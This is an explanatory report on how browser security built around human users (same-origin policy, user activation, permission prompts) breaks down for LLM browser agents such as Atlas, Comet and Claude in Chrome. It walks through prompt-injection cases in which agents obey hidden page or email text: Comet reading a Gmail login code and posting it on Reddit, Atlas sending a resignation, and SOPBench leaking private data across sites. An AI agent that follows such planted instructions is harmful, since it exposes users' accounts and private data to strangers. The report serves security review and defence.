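# How web security assumptions about human users fail for AI agents

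## What the web assumes about the person at the browser

Web security is the set of rules that lets people open pages written by strangers without losing control of their accounts, money or private data. Browsers and websites enforce many of these rules in code. Others depend on the person, who has to click before a page can open a pop-up window, check the address bar before typing a password, and answer when a site asks to use the camera. The central rule enforced in code dates from 1995, when Netscape added it to its Navigator browser shortly after JavaScript made pages programmable. Later protections also assumed that a person was reading the screen.

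A browser agent is a program built on a large language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. An agentic browser is a web browser with such a program built in or added as an extension. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Users ask these products to summarise a page, fill in a form or book a trip, often on sites where they have already signed in. The user may be looking at something else while the agent works. Whether an older web protection still works then depends on what its designers assumed about the user.

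### A bank page and an unknown page

Suppose a user has signed in to her bank in one browser tab and opened an unfamiliar page in another. Both pages can include scripts, which are small programs that run in her browser. The unfamiliar page may be harmless, or its owner may want her account details, but the browser's main protection works without determining which is true.

The browser sorts content by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin, roughly, as the scheme, host name and port of a web address. The scheme is the opening part, such as http or https; the host name identifies the site; and the port is a number that picks out one service on that host. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match. Even the http and https versions of one site are separate origins, because otherwise someone tampering with the unencrypted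 version on the network could use it to reach the encrypted one. Origins can still be coarse. Barth gives the example of a university where every student's home page shares a single origin, and he calls this granularity partly a historical artefact.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading or changing content from another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the check formally in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. Let o(w) be the triple (scheme, host name, port) of a page w. When a script running on page k asks for data from page s, the browser grants access only if o(k) = o(s). The bank and the unfamiliar page have different host names, so the browser denies the script access.

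The same-origin policy matters so much because sites use cookies to recognise people. When the user signs in, the bank's server gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests to the bank. She then has a logged-in session, in which the server treats a request that carries the right cookie as hers. Without the same-origin policy, a script on the unfamiliar page could request her account page, the browser could attach the cookie, and the script could read the balance.

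The policy generally forbids a page from reading data from another origin unless the other site opts in, but it generally allows the page to send requests there. Barth explains that a browser that blocked all cross-origin requests could not follow links between sites. The unfamiliar page can therefore still make the browser send a request to the bank, even if the page cannot read the reply. Sites guard against such forged requests with a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) token, a secret value in the site's own form that shows a request came from that site's page.

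A page can also embed another page in a frame, often from a different origin, as with an advertisement or a payment form. If the bank permits it, the unfamiliar page can load the bank's page in a frame, and the user then sees what looks like one document. The browser still treats the two pages as separate, and neither can read or interact with the other, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) explain in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. The user can see both, which is fine because the unfamiliar page has no access to what she has read.

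She can also move information across the boundary herself, for example by copying her account number from the bank and pasting it into the unfamiliar page. This breaks no rule. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy is meant to control automated flows of data, and that a manual copy counts as authorised because the user knows about the transfer and performs it. The web's designers deliberately left this channel open and relied on the user to control it.

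Barth's standard also distinguishes content by how much authority it has, which is important for agents. An image is passive and cannot access anything else in its origin, whereas an HTML document and its scripts can access everything there. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) sums up the principle that what a piece of content can do in a browser depends on what it is and where it comes from, whatever its wording. A sentence in an advertisement cannot send a request or open an account page, so the worst it can do is persuade whoever reads it.

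### How a browser agent reads and acts

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) surveyed 40 research papers and 68 popular open-source projects and found a common workflow. The agent interprets the user's goal, observes the current page, plans the next step, and executes it. Then it observes the changed page and repeats the cycle. The language model does the planning, while the ordinary code around it, which researchers call the harness, gathers the page content and operates the browser.

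An agent can observe a page in several forms:

- The page's markup, or more exactly the DOM (document object model), the structured record of elements that the browser builds from the markup and that scripts normally work with.
- The accessibility tree, a description of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers and other assistive software.
- A screenshot of the page as it appears to a person.

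Among the 68 projects, 67.7% use some structured text, 39.8% use screenshots or rendered layouts, and some support both. Iqbal explains that when the model works from text, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, the model returns one, and the harness clicks or types there. When the model works from a screenshot, it returns screen coordinates instead. Wu and colleagues found that 83.8% of projects use predefined rules to turn the model's choice into an actual click.

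Iqbal objects that all three views were built for other purposes. Screenshots suit people, the DOM suits scripts, and the accessibility tree suits assistive technology. None was designed to show a language model which party wrote which words. Once the harness has turned a page into one stretch of text, a third party's advertisement sits alongside the shop's own checkout button. The browser still tracks origins and frames, but the model has no reliable way to recover those boundaries from what it receives. Iqbal cites measurements showing that 92% of pages contain third-party content and that the median site in the top thousand includes content from 66 third parties.

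The agent also has a memory that spans sites. Wang and colleagues describe an interaction history that records the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step, so data from one page can remain available after the agent moves to another. *AgentTell* (2026) makes the same point about whole browsing sessions, in which one agent may complete several tasks on different websites with the same browser profile. In the bank example, an agent that has just read the user's balance still has it in context when it opens the unfamiliar page. A person would remember the balance too, but should know not to type it into a form there.

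How much damage an agent's mistake can do depends on what the agent is authorized to do. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort agents by where they run. An agent installed as a browser extension works in the user's everyday browser and has access to its tabs and logged-in sessions. Other agents start a fresh browser on the user's machine, without the main browser's cookies, or run on a remote computer. A user can still sign in during a task, and OpenAI's Operator, a remote agent that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2025, could preserve the sign-in information between sessions.

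Agents built into a browser are at the close end of this range. OpenAI describes the one in Atlas as viewing pages and taking actions in the user's browser "just as you would". Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that in some designs the agent "becomes" the user. When such an agent presses a button on the bank's page, the browser attaches the same cookie as it would for the user's own click, so the bank can't tell from the cookie which of them clicked.

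### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an agent finds in the content it reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The text can be in a product review, an email, an advertisement or a part of the page that no person would notice. An attacker only has to put the text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need a password or a flaw in the browser.

Older attacks also disguise instructions as data, and engineers have largely learned to stop them. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. The standard fix, the parameterised query, forces the database to treat the form's contents as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix can be applied to language models. A model receives one sequence of text and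 predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give other text priority, but the underlying system still does not separate data from instructions.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from systems engineer Norm Hardy, whose *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, and the billing records were lost.

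Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the person running it, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was to pass the program a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that the user's request could never use the compiler's own permission. A browser agent is in a similar position. It has the user's authority over her accounts, and it reads her requests alongside text from strangers who have no authority. Hardy could repair his compiler because its code had separate steps for writing statistics and writing debugging output, but in an agent the user's request and the stranger's text go into the same model. David C therefore thinks that designers should try to reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion, chiefly through safeguards outside the model, instead of waiting for a fix.

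OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) also states that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams and social engineering aimed at people. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email during the task and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, and expects further work like this to reduce the risk materially.

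A vendor has little to gain from overstating this problem, so the admission deserves weight. It rules out a complete fix, but not agents that almost never fall for an injection. Later models may well be much harder to mislead than the one OpenAI tested. As of November 2026, though, Wu and colleagues still measured an overall attack success rate of 32.55% across open-source agents. Their test covered harmful user requests and deceptive page design as well as injected text. The commercial agents did better but were not immune. The success rate varied significantly with the harness as well as the model, so a stronger model alone does not make a product safe.

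A protection that depends on the model not being tricked works only with some probability, and reviewers need to know how high that probability is. If ordinary code enforces the protection, it may hold even when the model is tricked.

### Code, presence and judgement

Web protections differ in what their guarantees assume about who is operating the browser, and some assume nothing. The browser compares two origins the same way whether a person, an agent or nobody is operating it. CSRF tokens don't depend on the operator either, and neither does sanitising, in which a site strips executable code from comments and other text that users submit. A site can also tell browsers not to display it inside other sites' frames, and they obey regardless of who is using them.

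Some protections require a person to be present. The clearest case is user activation, the browser's record that a user has just clicked or pressed a key, which certain features require before they run. *Sticky activation*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, lists the events that count: pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from a touchscreen, and pressing most keys. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not count, since either can happen without intent. The browser keeps one version of the record for the rest of the session and another for only a short time, about a second in the Chrome design described in Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs*. Some features use up the short-lived version. MDN's *Transient activation* explains that a script cannot open a pop-up that requires it unless the user has just interacted with the page.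 According to WebKit's *The User Activation API*, a frame from another origin gets no short-lived activation until the user activates something inside that frame.

These safeguards are meant to establish that an input event was deliberate. They don't record who produced it, because for most of the web's history a click was good evidence of a person. Bot checks (CAPTCHAs and hidden risk scores) do try to tell people from automated visitors, but they also assume that the visitor a site wants is human.

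Other protections need the person to look and judge. The address bar shows which site is open, but it helps only someone who reads it and notices that the name is wrong. Browsers show a permission prompt before a site may use the camera or learn the user's location. The web standards body W3C defines such permissions as representing a user's choice to allow or deny access, which presumes that a user made the choice. People also normally rely on seeing what they are about to click. Clickjacking exploits this by disguising a page so that the click lands on something the user didn't intend to click. Agent makers also rely on the user's judgement. OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to check the details when it does.

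These groups overlap, because code can carry out a check perfectly while what the check allows still depends on an assumption about people. For example, sanitising removes scripts from a stranger's comment but lets plain text through, which was safe in the browser because plain text could do nothing there except be read. Iqbal points out that an injected instruction is also plain text, so it passes the sanitiser, and the agent may then do with the user's authority what the sanitiser would have stopped a script from doing. The same-origin policy has a similar gap where it leaves copying and pasting to people. So even when code enforces a rule, the rule may no longer cover everything that can go wrong.

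### Silent failure

In a silent failure, a security check passes as designed but no longer guarantees what its designers intended. Suppose the unfamiliar page shows the bank in a frame, and the bank's settings allow this. The user asks her agent to summarise the page in a text box there. The agent reads everything visible, including the framed bank details, and types its summary into the box. The same-origin policy has nothing to block, because no script has read across origins and typing into a text box is normal behaviour. Yet information from the bank has reached the unfamiliar page without the user choosing to send it. Wang and colleagues use a case like this to show that the failure does not need an attacker, and their tests found that it happens in practice.

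A bot check that blocks the agent is a nuisance, but the failure is visible. The user finds her task unfinished, the site has a record of blocking a visitor, and someone can decide what to do about it. The browser also still stops a script on the unfamiliar page from reading the bank's page directly, as it would if no agent were installed.

Silent failures are harder to deal with because they leave little evidence. In the framed-bank example, the browser raises no warning, and the bank would find an ordinary visit with a valid cookie in its logs. There may also be no faulty line of code to repair. Hardy noticed that the code that wrote his compiler's debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated reason. Adding an agent to a browser can likewise break a check that nobody has changed.

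Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that some gave the agent the contents of frames from other origins and others did not. The same mechanism may therefore work in one browser and fail silently in another.

| What the guarantee presumes | Mechanism | What it should guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code enforces it, whoever drives | Same-origin policy | Code from one origin cannot read or change content from another |
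| Code enforces it, whoever drives | CSRF token | A request came from the site's own page |
| Code enforces it, whoever drives | Sanitising of submitted text | A stranger's contribution cannot run as code with the site's authority |
| Code enforces it, whoever drives | A site's refusal to appear in frames | Other sites cannot embed the page and disguise it |
| A person is present | User activation | Pop-ups and other sensitive features follow a deliberate act by the user |
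| A person is present | Bot checks | The visitor is a human being |
| A person judges what is on the screen | Address bar | The user knows which site will receive what she types |
| A person judges what is on the screen | The visible page at the moment of a click | The click does what the user believes it will do |
| A person judges what is on the screen | Permission prompts | A site gets the camera or location only if the user chooses to allow it |
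| A person judges what is on the screen | An agent's confirmation requests | A purchase or message goes ahead only after the user has checked it |

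## Recording what an agent can read and do in the user's browser

Protection differs between agentic browsers, so a review starts with an inventory of what the agent reads, does and remembers. Without one, a reviewer can't tell which older protections the agent affects. At a workshop in April 2026, University of Washington security researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner presented the first systematic inventory they knew of.

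They assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and looked at how far the rest of the browser would limit the damage. They weren't trying to find out how easily an attacker can fool the models.

### How the researchers tested for access

The study covered seven agentic browsers: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. Atlas had an ordinary chat assistant and a separate Agent Mode that could operate pages, so the researchers tested both. They left out Apple's Safari, which could only summarise pages. They ran the tests on macOS in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product.

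Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a set of small web pages on two domains. Each page, and each part of a page they wanted to test separately, named a different animal that a fictional person called Alice likes. For example, the main page mentioned cats, and a page framed inside it mentioned horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other animals marked hidden text, text further down than the user had scrolled, and text that appeared only if the browser had a particular cookie.

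Other reviewers could easily copy this method. It needs no private data, and it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it can see, which may be wrong.

The researchers recorded a "yes" if an agent succeeded at least once. When an agent failed or declined, they tried at least three times in new chats, because the same request can produce different results. A "no" is still weaker evidence than a "yes". An agent that reads frames on one try in five would fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so a few of the "no" entries could be wrong.

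An inventory should record the agent's settings along with its version and the date. The researchers let Atlas's Agent Mode use the user's logged-in sessions and set Claude to act without asking for approval at each step. A more cautious user might have got different results.

### What the agents read, did and kept

In the table below, "if allowed" means that the agent needed the user's permission or that the user had to add the tab to her request.

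| What the agent did | Brave Leo | Atlas | Atlas, Agent Mode | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome | Edge Copilot | Firefox AI Mode | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read frames from other origins | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read tabs from other origins | If allowed | Through chat memory | No | If allowed | If allowed | Yes | No | No |
| Read hidden elements | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
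| Read text the user had typed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read masked passwords | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Typed into a page when the user asked | No | If allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Typed into a page when the page asked | No | If allowed | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ran its own code in a page | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
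| Carried the current chat between tabs | No | No | No | Yes | If allowed | Yes | No | No |
| Drew on past chats in other tabs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Every agent also received pages as the signed-in user saw them. All seven products could therefore expose private content, and they differ mainly in where that content can be sent.

The first two rows bear most directly on the same-origin policy. Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet all read frames regardless of origin. The remaining agents left out all frames, even those from the page's own origin, which is more than the policy requires. No product, then, seems to have applied the same-origin policy to its agent's access to frames.

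Copilot never reported the contents of a frame, but it was the only agent that freely read tabs from other origins. Comet read a second tab only when it came from the same origin as the first. With Brave, Gemini and Claude, the user had to add the tab, a choice much like copying and pasting. A single grade for strictness would hide these differences, so it's better to record each kind of access separately.

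Hidden elements matter because an attacker can use them to give the agent instructions that the user can't see. They also matter on disguised pages, where the agent and the user may see different things. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could read a frame from another origin only as far as the user had scrolled, which suggests that they saw it in a screenshot. But both could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots, so they must have used the page's underlying data too. An agent can therefore observe one page in several ways, and a limit on one may not apply to the others.

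Text the user has typed but not yet submitted can be as sensitive as anything else on the page. An agent that reads it might repeat it in a summary or enter it on a fake website.

A prompt injection can make an agent produce a misleading summary. If the agent can also type and click, the injection could make it submit forms on the user's accounts, answer requests for consent, or supply the clicks that browsers treat as a sign of a human user. Gemini gained the ability to type and click in late January 2026, when Google released its Auto Browse feature. The researchers had already tested Gemini and found that it couldn't type into pages at all, so that entry was out of date before they published it.

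Claude was the only agent that ran its own code in pages, including inside frames from other origins. Anthropic built it as an extension with permission to access every site, while the other makers built their agents into the browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner regard running code in pages as the most dangerous capability on the list. Sites try to stop strangers' text from running as code, and an agent that writes and runs code on request could defeat those protections.

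The last two rows concern memory. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet what animals Alice likes, and it listed seven that it had gathered from earlier pages and conversations. An ordinary browser has no equivalent memory and keeps each site's stored data separate.

### What an attacker could do with this access

To move data from one site to another, an attacker needs an agent that can read content from the first site, can send it to the second, and follows instructions in the attacker's text. Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini with Auto Browse, Claude and Comet could all read and send data this way, so only the model's resistance to prompt injection prevented one site from obtaining another's data.

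Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft in Atlas's Agent Mode. When they asked the agent to summarise a page, it passed the contents of a frame from another origin to the page around it. The attack also worked in reverse, giving the framed page the contents of the outer one. The reverse attack worries them more because a private page can easily contain a third-party advertisement, while many sites don't let other sites frame their private pages, and browsers may withhold cookies from such frames.

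For the other three products, they found the access but no working injection, though they didn't try hard to find one. Other evidence suggests that the problem is general. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes real data theft through unnamed agentic browsers, and Wang and colleagues later measured frequent violations of the same-origin policy.

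The researchers also describe forgery, in which a page gets the agent to act on another site instead of reading from it. The agent might fill in and submit a form on that site's own page, so a CSRF token would not necessarily prevent the attack. The same four products had the access this requires. In a demonstration, Claude followed instructions in a framed page and changed the text of the page around it. This was not a full attack, because Claude first asked for confirmation and the researchers gave it.

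Memory poisoning may be harder to notice, and it doesn't need a prompt injection. Suppose the user visits a fake bank page that gives a false telephone number, and her agent reads it. The agent may well recognise the page as fake at the time. But when she asks for her bank's number weeks later, the agent may no longer be able to tell which of its stored facts came from that page. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on past chats in a way that would allow this. The researchers didn't test whether planted false information would come back, but they saw Atlas confuse material from different tabs when they asked it to remember which was which.

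In the University of Washington's news release, Roesner suggests that some agents mixed information from different origins because they were revising and compressing their memories. According to the release, an agent might accept an instruction it would have rejected on a web page once that instruction is in memory without its source. Roesner's group has since tested this idea on agents that keep memory files between sessions. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises the July 2026 finding that instructions planted in those files can affect both current and future sessions, though their effectiveness varies with the system, the model and the attacker's aim.

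The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what they call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Accounts of the others conflict:

- The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied.
- The project page by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, dated 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, and leaves out Perplexity.
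- The university's later release has Perplexity declining along with OpenAI, and Anthropic and Firefox not responding.

Probably Perplexity replied after the researchers finished the paper, and the project page has "Firefox" where it should have "Perplexity". Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, which is relevant because Edge came out as one of the safer products.

OpenAI's objection is fair but limited. The researchers used a simplified injection on pages they had built themselves, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. But they were testing what happens after an injection succeeds, and OpenAI itself doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. If the browser has no second barrier, that is a weakness even if this particular text would not have fooled the agent in ordinary use.

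### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked what an agent does, because their tests often couldn't show what it was able to do. If an agent leaves a frame out of its summary, a tester can't tell from the answer whether the browser never sent the frame to the model (an architectural limit) or the model received the frame and declined to use it (a refusal).

A prompt injection can make the model do something it would otherwise refuse to do, but it can't give the model data that the browser withholds unless the code has a bug.

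Firefox's AI Mode was the clearest case of a browser's design leaving frames out, because the researchers could read exactly what the model received. When the user pressed a button to summarise the page, Firefox wrote a request containing the outer page's text, with no mention of any frames, and showed it to her in the chat. Edge was probably not sending frames to the model either, since Copilot consistently answered that nothing in the page suggested a frame, but nobody outside Microsoft could check.

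A recorded "no" may not mean that an agent can't read the content. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries in early trials, but never did in the official tests. The researchers think the model may have been receiving the frames all along and leaving their text out. When Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow a page's instructions, the refusals came more clearly from the model. One agent's reply cited security protocols that did not allow it to follow instructions in web content.

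One such refusal proves little. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports a test using stronger attacks from professional testers. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, a couple of months before the university's study, attacks on the Opus 4.5 model succeeded 16.7% of the time. A product could therefore block a simple injection every time and still fail to stop about one in six attempts by a skilled attacker.

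The newer figures are much better. With Anthropic's current safeguards, no attack in the same test succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rates as low-severity. These results give users much more reason to rely on a model's refusals than if nobody had measured them. However, the test contains only attacks that Anthropic knows about, and the company calls prompt injection a moving target.

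Some limits combine both kinds. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the browser keeps a list of origins relevant to the user's task and shows the model frames only from those origins. Browser code withholds the other frames, but Chrome uses a second model for some of the decisions about which origins are relevant. Google shields that model from web content to make it harder to mislead. Parker also says that Chrome first shipped a simpler version, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing weeks later, found that Gemini read frames from other origins. Or Chrome may have counted their test frames as relevant. Either way, a reviewer needs to test the product as well as read about its design.

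It seems safest to record a "no" as a refusal unless the vendor documents a limit in code or the reviewer can see what the browser sends to the model. This will underrate some products, but the opposite mistake would leave the user relying on a limit that may not exist.

### What has changed since early 2026

At least six of the seven products have changed since the tests, some of them a great deal:

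- Atlas, the only browser with a full demonstration against it, has gone. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working, and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension has been able to read the user's open tabs since 15 October, and in one mode it can also operate them. Atlas's Agent Mode did not read other tabs, so in this respect the replacement has wider access.
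- Gemini's Auto Browse is reaching more people. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google had extended it to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India.
- Claude in Chrome now offers a mode in which an automatic check reviews each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows that the setting used in the study still exists, under the name "Skip all approvals", and that nothing checks Claude's actions there automatically. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that side-panel sessions now go into the user's history, whereas the study found that Claude did not save its chats. Claude also asks for permission before it opens financial sites. At the time of the study, Anthropic's guidance had described such sites as blocked.
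- Brave's Leo took no actions in the study. By May 2026 Brave had moved its agentic browsing feature from Nightly, its early test version, to all release channels, where users can opt in to try it. The agent works in a separate browser profile without the user's usual cookies, which is an architectural limit on what a misled agent can reach.
- Firefox has added an assistant called Smart Window. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window* says that it can't click buttons or fill in forms. It has more to draw on than the AI Mode in the study, however: Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* lists visited pages and stored memories among the things it can use.

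The change to Edge may be the most important one for anyone relying on the original results. The researchers' project page ranks Edge among the safer choices because its agent had limited features, and in their tests Copilot could not act on pages. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* now describes an agent that clicks, types and navigates, with access to the user's cookies and the open tabs in the same window, but not to saved passwords. The original test result may also have depended on the configuration, since Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) had announced multi-step actions three months earlier. Copilot was also the only agent that freely read tabs from other origins. If it still does, it can now both read other sites' data and act on pages, which is the access that cross-site theft requires, and Edge's safety depends much more on whether the model can resist prompt injection.

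## Checking whether websites are still kept apart

Browsers still enforce the same-origin policy when an agent is using them. A reviewer needs to know what the policy covers and how often agents move data in ways it doesn't cover.

### The rule and four sample addresses

The same-origin policy lets a script on one page read data from another page only if both addresses have the same scheme, host and port. The rest of the address, such as the folder and file name, makes no difference. If an address leaves out the port, the browser uses the default, which is 80 for http and 443 for https.

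Wang and colleagues give a worked example in which the data belongs to `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`. Its origin is (http, www.example.com, 80). They compare four other pages with it:

| Page running the script | Its origin | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | (http, www.example.com, 80) | Allowed | Only the file name |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | (https, www.example.com, 443) | Denied | Scheme and port |
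| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | (http, example.com, 80) | Denied | Host name |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | (http, www.example.com, 8080) | Denied | Port |

The page without "www" probably belongs to the same owner, and on many websites it would look identical, but the browser still denies access. The check is so reliable because the browser compares addresses without checking who owns them.

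Barth's standard allows access "if, and only if" the origins match, and then lists exceptions. Pages from different origins can pass messages through the postMessage interface. A site can also use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) to let other origins read some of its data. In both cases, a script from another origin can read a site's data only if that site cooperates.

### Why a working rule doesn't stop the agent

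The browser makes this comparison only when a script requests data. When an agent reads the bank's page and later types into another site's page, no script has requested data, so the browser never compares the two origins.

Like the user, the agent is free to copy from one page to another, but it does so automatically. So the policy's exception for users now covers a program that strangers can influence.

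According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the policy is meant to let people visit untrusted websites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. If an unfamiliar page gets a user's bank balance through her agent, it silently defeats that purpose.

One well-known way around the policy is to get a malicious script into the bank's own page, where it has the bank's origin. Wang and colleagues point out that with an agent, the attacker can instead put text on the receiving page, and the agent may treat that text much as a browser treats a script. This attack may not depend on any flaw that the bank could fix.

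Browser makers can't simply apply the old comparison of origins to the agent. A script receives data unchanged and from one origin, but an agent might summarise a bank statement, calculate an average from it, or combine it with text from four other pages. To apply the rule, the browser would have to know which pages contributed to each thing the agent writes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded from their tests that, without that information, the barrier between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

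### A login code stolen through Comet

Chaikin and Sahib, two Brave employees, demonstrated the problem in Perplexity's Comet in August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, they explain that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating the user's request from the page's text.

In the demonstration, the user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. One of the comments contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them, found the user's email address in her Perplexity account, and read a one-time login code in her Gmail, where she was already signed in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could have used them to take over her Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and the attacker only needed to be able to post a comment on Reddit.

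Chaikin and Sahib conclude that when an assistant follows malicious instructions like these, the same-origin policy and CORS are "effectively useless". That fairly describes what happened between the three sites in the demonstration. But the same-origin policy still matters because it stops an ordinary script on one site from reading the user's webmail. If browsers dropped it, attackers could use such a script instead of having to fool an agent.

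Brave was developing its own browser agent at the time, so it had a commercial interest in exposing a rival's weaknesses. But its demonstration was specific, and Perplexity acknowledged the problem two days after Brave reported it on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Reviewers should probably test again when a vendor announces a fix.

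### How often agents leak data under attack

One demonstration can't show how often this happens. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a set of tests designed to measure it. They call the page that data comes from the source and the page that receives it the sink. There are ten kinds of source page:

- online shops, banks and airlines
- email, calendars and private messages
- human resources portals and document workspaces
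- health insurers and pharmacies

The five kinds of receiving page imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, and there are 50 pairings in total. Most of the pages are synthetic, so the researchers could test for leaks of medical and financial details without using anyone's real data.

Each run had two steps. The user first asked the agent to do a harmless task involving private information on the source page. She then moved to the receiving page and asked for another harmless task, such as replying to a post. That page contained instructions for the agent to disclose the information from the first step.

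The agent already had the private data in its history, so unlike Comet in Brave's demonstration, it didn't have to fetch anything. Starting a new conversation before visiting an unfamiliar site should therefore help against the attack in SOPBench, unless the product also draws on past conversations. It wouldn't help if the agent could open the user's webmail and fetch the data again.

The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the attacker wanted. An agent that revealed half of an address, or described a prescription in its own words, would have passed, so actual leakage may be higher than the reported rates.

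The tests covered five systems: the older research agents VisualWebArena and SeeAct, the newer open-source browser BrowserOS, and the commercial products Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. The open-source systems had 100 runs for each pairing. The commercial products had only three because someone had to operate them by hand.

Three runs say very little about any one pairing, but together they make 150 for each combination of product and model. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these runs used attack text that the researchers had written by hand. The table shows the average rate across all ten kinds of source page for three of the receiving pages:

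| Agentic browser | Model | X | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% | 97% |
| Perplexity Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 60% | 93% |
| Perplexity Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 54% | 20% | 98% |

Google Forms had the highest rate in every row. An attacker can control an entire form, but usually only a post or a comment on Reddit. Forms also exist to collect information, so a request for personal details probably looks like part of the task.

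Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on BrowserOS, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote the text and kept the versions that worked best. This raised the rate on Reddit from 20% to about half. They didn't run this attack on Atlas or Comet, again because of the manual work, so the commercial products might have done worse against a more persistent attacker.

The results don't seem to be an artifact of using synthetic pages. In a smaller test with saved copies of real web pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 40% to 98% of runs, depending on the pairing.

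The newer agent showed some sign of progress. With the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, the older SeeAct had a violation rate above 80% in 32 of the 50 pairings, compared with 21 for BrowserOS. The researchers suggest that newer products have better safeguards, such as BrowserOS's standing warning to its model about prompt injection. Models have also improved since these tests, and OpenAI has retired Atlas. Hardly any attacks succeeded in Anthropic's August 2026 results, so the best current products would probably do much better on SOPBench. The rates above are therefore a poor guide to any product on sale in December 2026, but they show that browsers relied on the model to keep sites apart, and that in the first half of 2026 it often failed to.

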